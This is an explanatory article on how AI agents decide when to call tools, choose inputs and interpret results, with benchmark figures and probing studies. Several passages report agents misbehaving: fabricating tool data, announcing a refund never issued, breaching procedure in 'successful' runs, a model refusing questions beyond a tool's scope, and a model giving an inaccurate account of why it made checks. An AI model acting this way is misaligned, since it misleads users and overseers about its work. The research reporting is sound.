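# How AI agents misjudge tool use: when to call a tool, what to ask it, and how far to trust the answer

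## How an agent calls a tool, and the judgements each call requires

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot look up an order, move money or load a web page, but it can write a request for another program to do these things. This request is a tool call, and the programs the model can use are its tools. They include databases, code runners, web browsers and anything else with an API, the interface through which one program makes requests of another. Much of an agent's usefulness depends on whether the model calls tools at the right moments and draws the right conclusions from the results.

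### The loop

A developer first describes each tool to the model, giving its name, what it does, when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, and take up space there. The input doesn't include the tool's code, so the model has to rely on the description. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the tool correctly from the description alone.

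The software around the model, known as the harness, then runs a cycle. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the tool descriptions and the user's request.
2. The model writes either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs.
3. If there is a call, the harness runs the tool. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it.
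4. The harness adds the call and the tool's answer, the tool result, to the context (all the text the model can see when it writes its next step) and sends everything back.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a reply with no call in it.

Here is a call that looks up an order, in the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, and after it the result:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
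  "name": "get_order",
  "input": { "order_id": "4417" }
}
```

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
  "content": "item 81, lamp: 38.50; item 82, bulbs: 22.50; total: 61.00; paid by card 2207; tracking number RX550"
}
```

The matching identifiers link the result to the call. If the tool fails, the harness can return the error message as the content and add an `is_error` field set to true. There is no equivalent field for a result that is well formed but wrong.

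No step in the cycle checks that the job is finished. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools, or when its reply reaches a length limit or is a refusal. All the information gathered along the way is kept in a single, growing text. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, point out that in the standard design the model must find the relevant facts again among old results, messages and rules each time it decides what to do next.

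### A refund from start to finish

Suppose an agent at the help desk of an online shop has three tools: `get_order`, which reads the orders database; `issue_refund`, which instructs a payments API to send money back; and `open_page`, a browser. Under the shop's rules, which are in its instructions, the agent may refund damaged goods that the customer reports within 30 days of delivery, but only to the original payment method and only once the customer has agreed to the amount. On 20 November a customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for her money back.

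The model calls `get_order` and receives the record above. The record has no delivery date, so the model calls `open_page` to load the carrier's tracking page for parcel RX550, which gives the delivery date as 12 November. That was eight days ago, which is within the limit. The model offers the customer a refund of €38.50 to the card ending in 2207, and the loop pauses until she answers. When she agrees, the model calls `issue_refund` with the order number, the lamp's item number, the amount and the card. The payments API returns a refund number and the status "completed". The model passes these on to the customer and makes no further calls. The record of such an attempt, including its reasoning, calls, results and final answer, is called a trajectory.

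The case is invented, but researchers test agents on very similar ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, and uses a language model to play the customer. The tool for returning goods takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method. Under the shop's written policy (reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, 2025), the agent must identify the customer. Before making any change to an order, it must also list the details and get an explicit yes.

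### Six judgements

At each point in the refund the model could have gone wrong. It had to recognise that it could not know the delivery date without looking, and that the browser was the place to look. It had to pick the lamp's price out of a record with three prices in it. It took the tracking page at its word, reasonably enough here. Had the payments API returned an error, it would have had to work out what to do about that, and at the end it had to recognise that nothing remained to be done. This gives six judgements:

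| Judgement | What the agent must settle | How it could fail in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether this step requires a tool | It assumes a delivery date and never opens the tracking page |
| Choice and inputs | Which tool to call, and with what | It enters the item number of the bulbs |
| Reading | What the result means | It takes the order total, €61.00, for the price of the lamp |
| Trust | Whether to believe the result | It accepts a delivery date earlier than the order itself |
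| Retrying | What to do after a call fails | The payments API times out after sending the money, and the agent sends it again |
| Stopping | Whether the work is complete | It announces the refund without having called `issue_refund` |

An agent can get one of these judgements right and the next one wrong. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), researchers had agents answer questions from small knowledge bases and made some of the sources fail. After every result, they recorded what the agent thought of it and what the agent did next. Agents that had just correctly judged a result useless rarely decided to stop. Agents can also stop too early. In some of the failed runs that Uddin and colleagues examined, the agent looked up the right records but handed the customer to a human at the first problem with a payment method, although the rules gave it a way to continue.

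The model doesn't have to make all of these judgements itself. If the developer's code already holds the order number, OpenAI advises giving the model a function `submit_refund()` with no inputs and having the code fill in the number. A tool can also check what it receives. In *τ-bench*, a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error message that the model can react to. The airline's baggage allowance appears only in the written policy, so the agent has to apply it without such a check, and a wrong number of bags goes through.

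### Why one score cannot locate the fault

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks completed. In *τ-bench*, a run scores 1 if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. The refund agent would therefore get 0 whether it picked the bulbs, misread the total, gave up after a timeout or never called the payments API. *ToolFailBench* (2026) observes that end-to-end success can mix planning, retrieval, tool choice, execution and the use of results in the answer. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) sorted failed runs by what the agent did after its first tool error, and found that models with similar accuracy failed in different ways. GPT-4o often kept calling tools to no effect, while Kimi-K2.6 was more prone to using them too little. A limit on repeated calls might therefore help GPT-4o, but it wouldn't fix Kimi-K2.6's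 underuse of tools.

The visible error in a failed call may not show where the failure began. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) distinguishes the symptom of a failure from its source. A wrong input may come from earlier confusion about which tool to use, and an apparent tool breakdown may come from a corrupted input. A refund of €61.00 looks like an input error, but its source is a misreading one step earlier. The benchmark uses fixed rules to trace each failure to the earliest faulty stage, but only within a single call.

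Calls are harder to score when they form a chain. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks in which each call uses the value that the previous one returned. When they compared the calls with a fixed reference solution, every call after a mistake counted as wrong, because the model no longer had the value it needed to match the reference. When they instead checked whether each call followed correctly from the value the model had, two small models did only somewhat worse after a mistake than before it, so much of the apparent collapse came from the scoring rule.

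*τ-bench* acknowledges that a score of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since an agent might return the goods without asking the customer first. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) audited successful runs on that benchmark and found breaches of procedure in 27 to 78 per cent of them. The exact figures deserve some caution because the auditor, GPT-5, was also one of the three models under test, although the researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand.

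Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, give a formula that separates clean successes from rescued ones. Let *q* be the share of runs in which every call could be executed, *s* the success rate among those runs, and *r* the success rate among runs with at least one invalid call. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = q\,s + (1-q)\,r$$

On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 0.94 of runs when following an unchecked plan, but *q* was only 0.47. Clean runs can make up at most 0.47 of that 0.94, so at least half of the successes came after a call that could not run. *q* also misses some errors, because it measures only whether a call can run, and a call that refunds the wrong amount usually can.

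Testing each judgement separately does not replace testing whole tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, found that strong performance on sub-tasks does not reliably carry over to the whole task.

### From prompting to training

The loop's forerunners include MRKL, which used a language model to route sub-problems to specialised modules, and WebGPT, which browsed the web for evidence; both are mentioned in a survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The loop in its present form dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model alternate between reasoning and acting. At each step the model receives the context so far, a sequence of observations and actions, and writes either an action, which brings back a new observation, or a "thought", which changes nothing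 outside the context but is meant to guide the next step. Yao, Zhao and colleagues did not train the model for this, but prompted a large model, PaLM-540B, with a handful of worked examples. On a text-based household game and a simulated shopping site, this method beat systems trained by imitation or by trial and error by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively. The model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

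The reason ReAct worked is open to dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and concluded that the gains came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, and that interleaving thought and action contributed little. Even so, Noorain and colleagues describe the ReAct loop as the one most agent frameworks still follow. Developers now train the behaviour into the model. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, for instance, describes models trained to use tools within their reasoning.

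Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) took an early step in that direction with *Toolformer*. They gave a model of 6.7 billion parameters a few human-written examples for each tool, then had it insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into ordinary web text. They kept the calls that helped the model predict the words that followed, and trained it further on the result. In use, they allowed it only one call per input because they feared it might keep calling tools and never answer. With that limit, the agent handling the refund could look up the order but make no further calls.

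Toolformer is a case of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce examples token by token. For an agent the examples are trajectories, usually of successful attempts. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the task, *y* the example trajectory, *θ* the model's adjustable weights, and *M* the set of positions whose tokens the model is to learn to write. Put plainly, training makes each token of the example more probable, given everything before it. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to develop machine-learning systems, includes in *M* only what the agent wrote and leaves the tool results as context. The early ReAct experiments with fine-tuning drew no such line. They trained smaller models on 3,000 trajectories to reproduce thoughts, actions and observations alike, so the models were also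 learning to write the tools' side of the exchange.

Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with the example to copy. The model makes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y)]$$

that is, the average score *R* over tasks *x* from a training set *D* and attempts *y* by the model itself, with the tools answering as it goes. If *R* depends only on whether the final answer or end state is right, as in *τ-bench*, it is an outcome-only reward.

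The formula leaves open how to adjust the weights. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an "advantage" according to how its reward *r* compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

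Suppose the agent tries the refund four times and succeeds once. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures −0.58 each. With an outcome-only reward, every token the model wrote in an attempt carries that attempt's advantage, so if the successful run included a pointless visit to some web page, training reinforces the visit as well. (In practice the method also limits how far a single update can move the model.)

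*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one equation, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed set of examples and the coefficient is always 1. GRPO uses text the model itself generates, and the coefficient can be negative, so the model also learns from its poor outputs.

Developers commonly use SFT first, then RL. The formula for the advantage suggests one reason. If a model cannot yet write a valid call, all its attempts score 0, so none has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing from them. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), on chemistry tools, reports that an untuned model trained with RL is slow to learn the format of a call. *VepAgent* (2026), a system that predicts events in video, called its tools less and less as training went on when trained with RL alone, so its developers added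 SFT first. The SFT stage can be short. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a model for operations research, trained on 1,410 demonstrations in 25 updates before GRPO began.

The demonstrations often come from another model. *MLToolBench* used a language model to write guidance for each task on which diagnostic tools to call and how to act on their results. Gemini 3.6 Flash then attempted the tasks with this guidance in its prompt, and its attempts were collected as demonstrations. The student model learns to make the calls from these demonstrations, with the guidance removed from its inputs.

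## Deciding whether a tool is needed

Before the refund agent chooses a tool, it has to decide whether the step requires one. Overuse is calling a tool that isn't needed, which wastes time and money and sometimes leads to a wrong answer when the agent would have been right without the tool. Underuse is failing to call a tool that is needed, in which case the agent usually guesses. Both terms depend on what "needed" means, and researchers define it in two ways.

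Under one definition, whether a tool is needed depends only on the question. Every model has to look up today's weather in Paris, and no model needs a search engine to paraphrase a paragraph it has just received. Human annotators or a strong language model can therefore label each question once for all models. Under the other definition, the need for a tool also depends on the model. A large model may multiply two three-digit numbers reliably when a small one can't, in which case only the small one needs a calculator.

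### Clear cases

*ToolFailBench* classifies tasks as needing a tool or not based on the question alone. It has 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the user wants a specific value, such as a share's current price-earnings ratio, which a simulated tool supplies. This value deliberately differs from the one a model has probably memorised, so that answers from memory can be detected. The other 250 are control tasks, in which the model has the same tools but should answer directly because the question is one of general knowledge, such as how dollar-cost averaging works.

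A rule-based program and two language models vote on what went wrong in each run. There are four labels for failures of tool use:

- *Tool-Skip*: the model makes no valid call on a task that requires one.
- *Result-Ignore*: it calls the tool but doesn't use what came back.
- *Output-Fabrication*: it calls the tool and adds invented data to the answer.
- *Unnecessary-Tool-Use*: it calls a tool on a control task.

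Nineteen models completed the whole suite with valid records. Here are six of them, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | Clean tool use (required tasks) | Tool-Skip (required tasks) | Unnecessary-Tool-Use (control tasks) | Correct direct answers (control tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 0.8 | 97.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
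| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 77.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |

Grok-4.3 had the highest score, though its lead over the next model is within the margin of error. Seventeen of the nineteen models called a tool on fewer than 2 per cent of the control tasks. For all but one model, skipping the tool was the commonest failure on the required tasks; Llama-3.1-8B more often called the tool and ignored the result. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about equally large and differ by 89 percentage points on the control tasks. Nor can the Llama models simply be too eager, because they also skipped the tool on a fifth to a quarter of the tasks that required it. (Some of those skips may be botched attempts. A call that the model writes into its answer as plain text, where no software executes it,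 counts as a skip.)

These scores partly measure how well the models follow instructions. The finance prompt, for example, tells the model not to answer from memory when the user wants a specific value, says that its training data is "stale by months or years", and lists the kinds of question that need no tool. Most of the models could evidently apply a written rule to clear-cut questions, but the benchmark has no borderline ones.

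Tools can also make answers worse without being called, which a count of needless calls doesn't capture. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, with and without a related but useless tool. A question about the capital of Australia, for example, came with a tool for looking up data on places. The models answered 98.2 per cent of questions correctly without the tool and 63.5 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 per cent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of cases. Asked about an anemometer while it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It was right not to call the tool, but it seems to have treated the tool's scope as the limit of what it was allowed to answer. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its accuracy to 64.4 per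 cent. Two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost almost no accuracy when given the tool.

### Cases that depend on the model

For questions in the middle, *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a test instead of an annotator to decide whether a tool is needed. The model answers the question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its sampling. The tool is unnecessary for that model if all ten answers are right, and necessary if any is wrong. The researchers then provide the tool, ask again, and record whether the model calls it.

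They ran the test on four small open models with 4,000 arithmetic problems, where the tool was a calculator, and with the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, where it was a search engine. Necessity varied a great deal between models. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 14 per cent of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52 per cent. Crossing need with behaviour gives four outcomes, shown here as percentages of all questions:

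| Model | Questions | Needed and called | Needed, not called (underuse) | Not needed, called (overuse) | Not needed, not called | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 11.0 | 3.5 | 38.2 | 47.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 6.3 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 67.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 10.5 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 13.2 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 54.0 |
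| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 8.4 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 60.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 12.6 | 18.7 | 23.1 | 45.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 12.0 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 57.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 7.1 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 32.8 |

The mismatch ranges from 26.5 to 54.0 per cent on arithmetic and from 30.8 to 41.8 per cent on TruthfulQA. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator and underused the search engine, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse. A general instruction to call tools less often would therefore help Qwen3-8B on arithmetic but hurt it on factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator on 25 per cent of the problems for which it needed one and on 31 per cent of those it could solve alone, so its calls were slightly worse than random.

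In the same figures, an agent that never called a tool would have had a lower mismatch rate than the real one in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic. This is a weak argument for removing tools, because the mismatch rate gives an unnecessary calculator call, which uses almost no resources, the same weight as a wrong answer that a search would have prevented. Judging how bad each error is requires considering the resources a call uses and the benefit it brings.

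### What a call is worth

*ToolGate* (2026) describes the choice as a value-of-information problem, an idea it traces to work by Howard in 1966. An agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected improvement in the final result exceeds the cost of getting it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, turn this into something measurable. They run each task *x* twice, once without the tool and once with a compulsory call, and score both results between 0 and 1. The tool's utility is the difference:

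$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{tool}}(x) - s_{\text{no tool}}(x)$$

The model needs the tool if its score without the tool is below an acceptable level. Need limits utility, because a model that already scores 1 has nothing to gain. But a model that needs the tool may still not benefit from it, because the search may return nothing useful or the model may misuse the results. Utility can also be negative. The third element of the framework is affordability, meaning whether the gain justifies the price. If the agent is limited to *K* calls, it should use them on the *K* tasks with the largest positive gains.

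For a single decision that is either right or wrong, the rule comes down to one line. Let *p* be the chance of deciding correctly without the call, *q* the chance with it, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the call. The call is worth making if

$$(q - p)\,L > c$$

Suppose the agent in the refund example, going by usual delivery times, would be right 90 per cent of the time about whether the lamp arrived within the last 30 days. With the tracking page, which is occasionally wrong, it would be right 98 per cent of the time. A mistaken decision costs €38.50 and loading the page costs €0.02. The expected saving from fewer mistakes is 0.08 × €38.50 = €3.08, so the agent should load the page. If a mistake cost only €0.10, the expected saving would be €0.008, which is less than the cost of loading the page.

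A missing fact matters only if it could change the decision. Now suppose the order record shows that the customer ordered on 5 November. She is writing on the 20th, so the parcel cannot have arrived more than 15 days ago. The agent still doesn't know the delivery date, and by the ten-run test it would need the tracking page to state it. But every possible delivery date leads to the same refund, so *q* equals *p*, the gain is zero, and the call isn't worth even two cents.

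Tool calls make answers worse often enough to matter. In one test by Wu and colleagues, models described 500 people, places and things taken from real chat logs, and a language model scored the descriptions for factual accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of them, and web search improved its answer in 44 per cent of those cases. On the 150 it could already describe well, search made the answer worse in 32 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose for itself and searched on 32 per cent of the tasks. Choosing the better of the first two runs for each task in hindsight would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39 per cent. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong tasks. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is luck, however, because picking the better of two runs raises the score even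 when they differ only by chance.

A model can need a tool and still not benefit from calling it. An extreme case involved word problems with very large numbers, where Llama-3.2-3B called a calculator on 97 per cent of the problems and scored 0.02. When the researchers kept only its earliest calls, covering at most a fifth of the problems, the score rose to 0.14. The model needed help with the arithmetic but often failed to integrate the calculator into its solution.

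The researchers trained small classifiers on the models' internal states to predict need, and for most of the open models these were more accurate than the models' own statements about whether they needed help. Classifiers for utility were much less reliable, presumably because utility also depends on the quality of the tool's reply and how well the model uses it. Acting on need alone can lower a model's score. When the need classifier was used to decide when to call the tool, Mistral-3.1-24B's calculator use rose from 5 per cent of the word problems to 43 per cent, and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

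### Knowing and acting

A classifier can predict whether a tool is needed more accurately than the model reports it. The model may decide badly because it has no usable information about its own limits, or because that information has little influence on whether it makes a call.

Researchers look for such information with linear probes. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

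$$P(\text{tool necessary}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit known cases. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict necessity, as measured by the ten-run test, and another to predict whether the model would call the tool. They scored both on unseen questions with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The call was easy to predict from most layers. Necessity was moderately predictable on arithmetic, where the probe scored 0.4 or higher across many layers for most of the models, and less predictable on TruthfulQA.

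The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. If the need for a tool determined whether the model called it, the two directions would probably be similar. They sometimes were in the middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. But they were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, which determine the first word of the reply. In a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine of the angle between them there was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

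The researchers then checked, for each question, whether the probe's reading matched the actual need for a tool and whether the model's action matched the reading. In most of the mismatches between need and action, the probe's reading was correct and the model acted against it, even when the probe was close to certain. They call this a "knowing-doing gap". They also used the probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, the mismatch on unseen questions fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent on arithmetic and from 30.5 to 19.9 per cent on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 37.8 to 14.8 per cent on arithmetic and from 28.7 to 15.9 per cent on TruthfulQA.

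Asking the models whether a tool was necessary worked badly. Their yes-or-no answers on arithmetic had correlations of 0.07 to 0.23 with actual need, and Llama-3.1-8B answered no for all 817 TruthfulQA questions.

Sun, Liu and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which tested six open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 18 simulated environments, each with three levels of difficulty. Some test whether the model can do a calculation, others whether it can recall a fact or work through a long procedure without error. By default the models overused tools. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. A probe on the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted which tasks the model would fail without tools. Given one such task and one the model could do alone, the probe ranked them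 correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Their intervention, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe's verdict to write the first sentence of the model's reply. The sentence announces either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model carries on from there. They compared it with instructions in the prompt, with and without an order to reason about the need for a tool first. The figures are averages over the six models on 2,250 single-step tasks, relative to a neutral prompt:

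| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −1.0 | −0.06 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −8.4 | −0.46 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly", reasoning first | −19.7 | −1.00 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −28.7 | −0.71 |
| Probe&Prefill | −1.7 | −0.48 |

Asking the model to use tools sparingly cut about as many calls as the probe did but reduced accuracy five times as much, because it suppressed necessary calls along with needless ones. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* makes the same point about prompts and explicit reasoning in general.

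 They change how often a model calls tools overall, that 2026 paper argues, without picking out the cases that need correcting.

Some failures don't show up in the averages. Instructing Llama-3.1-8B to reason first cut its accuracy from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, because the model wrote that it would call a tool but then produced no valid call. Probe&Prefill also lowered the model's accuracy, to 69.7 per cent, while simply asking it to use tools sparingly raised accuracy to 81.4 per cent.

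*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the decision to call a tool to a single direction in the model's hidden states. It finds that the tool descriptions and format instructions in the prompt create a default towards calling, which the model suppresses when it answers directly. On that account, a needless call happens when the model fails to suppress this default, and may involve no judgement about need. Researchers can also push the hidden states along such a direction, which in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) raised accuracy on open-domain questions from 0.29 to 0.56, with about one search per question.

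It is doubtful how much of this should be called "knowing". A probe shows that information about need can be extracted from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues could switch calls on and off by pushing hidden states along the direction for calling, but they had no such test for the direction for need, and they describe that evidence as correlational. The probe may also be detecting how hard the question looks. Need was easier to predict for arithmetic, where a sum with thirty terms looks hard, than for factual questions, whose wording reveals little about their difficulty. Sun and colleagues checked this by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At about the same number of calls, it reached 82.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.8 per cent for the probe trained on need, and they accept that surface cues may account for part of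 the signal.

The claim that most errors arise between knowing and acting is further weakened by how the researchers train the probe, which is to agree with actual need. The more closely it agrees, the more of the mismatches must fall in the second stage, even if the probe reads only the length of the sum. The right angles between the probes' directions are also weak evidence, since two probes can learn different directions and still make similar predictions.

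The experiments are also narrow. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so they used only open models, with at most 70 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues tested two domains, with one simple tool in each. When Sun and colleagues applied their probe to six established sets of factual questions without retraining it, its ranking accuracy dropped to between 68 and 80 per cent.

The practical finding holds despite these objections. Whatever the probes are picking up is available before the model writes a word, and decisions based on it are often better than the model's own. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* also found a gap between judgement and action, without using probes. Some of its agents called a failing source's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time but seldom acted on those verdicts.

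### Hard cases

A model that gets a certain kind of sum right nine times in ten will pass the ten-run test with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the calculator will usually count as necessary. With five runs it would usually count as unnecessary, and with fifteen it would count as necessary almost four times in five. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on arithmetic, where the average share of problems that count as needing a tool rises from 26.2 per cent with five runs to 32.0 with ten and 34.7 with fifteen. The number of runs is in effect a choice about how much unreliability to tolerate, and the cost-benefit rule makes that choice explicit. If the calculator is always right and a call costs two cents, the call is worth making whenever a mistake would cost more than twenty cents, which may be true of a sum in an invoice but not of the same sum in a pub quiz.

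The ten-run test fails in a different way for facts that may have changed since training. A model asked who runs a certain company may give the same name ten times out of ten, and an answer key as old as the training data would mark it correct. If a tenth of companies change their chief executive each year and the training data ended eighteen months ago, the name has about a 15 per cent chance of being out of date (1 − 0.9¹·⁵), however consistently the model gives it. Whether a tool is needed therefore depends on the date as well as on the question and the model. A probe trained on old answer keys would have the same problem. The model needs today's date and an estimate of how quickly facts of this kind change. The prompt in *ToolFailBench* removes the need for the estimate by forbidding answers from memory for a whole class of questions, which is crude but sensible for prices.

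An agent may also make a check only to reassure the user. Suppose a customer asks whether the agent is sure about the delivery date, and the agent reloads the same tracking page. By Wu and colleagues' definition, the call has no utility because it cannot improve the answer. One could count the customer's peace of mind as part of the gain, and that may be worth the two cents the call costs. But a check gives grounds for confidence only if its result could have been different. Asking the payments API whether the refund went through meets that condition, while reloading a page that can only show the same information does not, although the agent may still have reason to reload it if the customer insists.

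Agents also make such checks without being asked. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a model a simulated door, several keys and a current register showing which key worked. Yin told the model that inspecting a key would only repeat what was in the register and that it could open the door directly. In 14 of 48 sessions, the model inspected the working key first, learned nothing new, and then opened the door with it. When a short exchange about penguins came before the task, the model inspected no keys in 48 sessions. It opened the door every time in both conditions, so measuring only task completion would not have shown the difference.

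A follow-up experiment suggests that the extra checks were due to the order of the tool list rather than caution. With two working keys, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was at the top of the list, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. When Yin asked the model about the checks afterwards, it attributed them to caution, and none of the eight explanations Yin collected mentioned the order of the list. The experiments cover one model and a small artificial task, and they don't measure the value of checks that could reveal something new.

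## Choosing the tool and its inputs, and recognising that none will do

Once the refund agent has decided that a step requires a tool, it has to write the call, and it can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | Example from the refund | Does a format check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | To find out what the customer paid for the lamp, the agent opens the shop's product page, which shows today's price, instead of calling `get_order` | No |
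| Malformed call | It calls `issue_refund` with the amount "about 38 euros", where the schema requires a number | Yes |
| Wrong value | It calls `issue_refund` with the item number and price of the bulbs | No |
| No suitable tool | The customer wants a replacement lamp, which none of the three tools can send, and the agent calls `issue_refund` anyway | No |

A format check compares the call with the tool's schema. It tests whether the tool exists and whether the required inputs are present and of the right type, but not whether the call does what the customer wants. The bulbs and the lamp both belong to order 4417, so a call that refunds the bulbs would pass. Developers can write stricter checks, though these have gaps too. Code that compares the refund with the item's price would reject €38.50 for the bulbs, which cost €22.50, but it would accept €22.50.

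The error in the last row is tool hallucination, which means inventing a tool or using an irrelevant one when no suitable tool is available. If the agent invents a tool called `send_replacement`, the harness can't find it and returns an error. If the agent uses `issue_refund`, the call succeeds and the customer gets money instead of a lamp.

### Scores on live tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on real tools. Its 1,000 tasks run on 36 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In each task the model is given 6 to 37 tools and needs about four of them. The others are distractors, often with similar purposes, and the request never names a tool. A language model marks the final answer against a list of facts the answer should contain, and the answer passes with at least 75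 per cent of the marks.

Meta's Muse Spark came first, passing 82.2 per cent of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June 2026 the best score on the public leaderboard of Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, was 83.6 per cent, and stronger models have come out since. Scores from before April 2026 are not comparable with later ones, because Scale AI changed the judge that month and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 calls.

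An automated diagnosis assigned each failed run one main cause. Multiplying the share of failures due to each cause by the model's failure rate gives a rough count per 100 tasks:

| Model | Tasks passed | Failed: wrong tool | Failed: malformed call | Failed: no tool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
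| GLM-5.1 | 75.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| o3 Pro | 44.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 22.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 15.4 |

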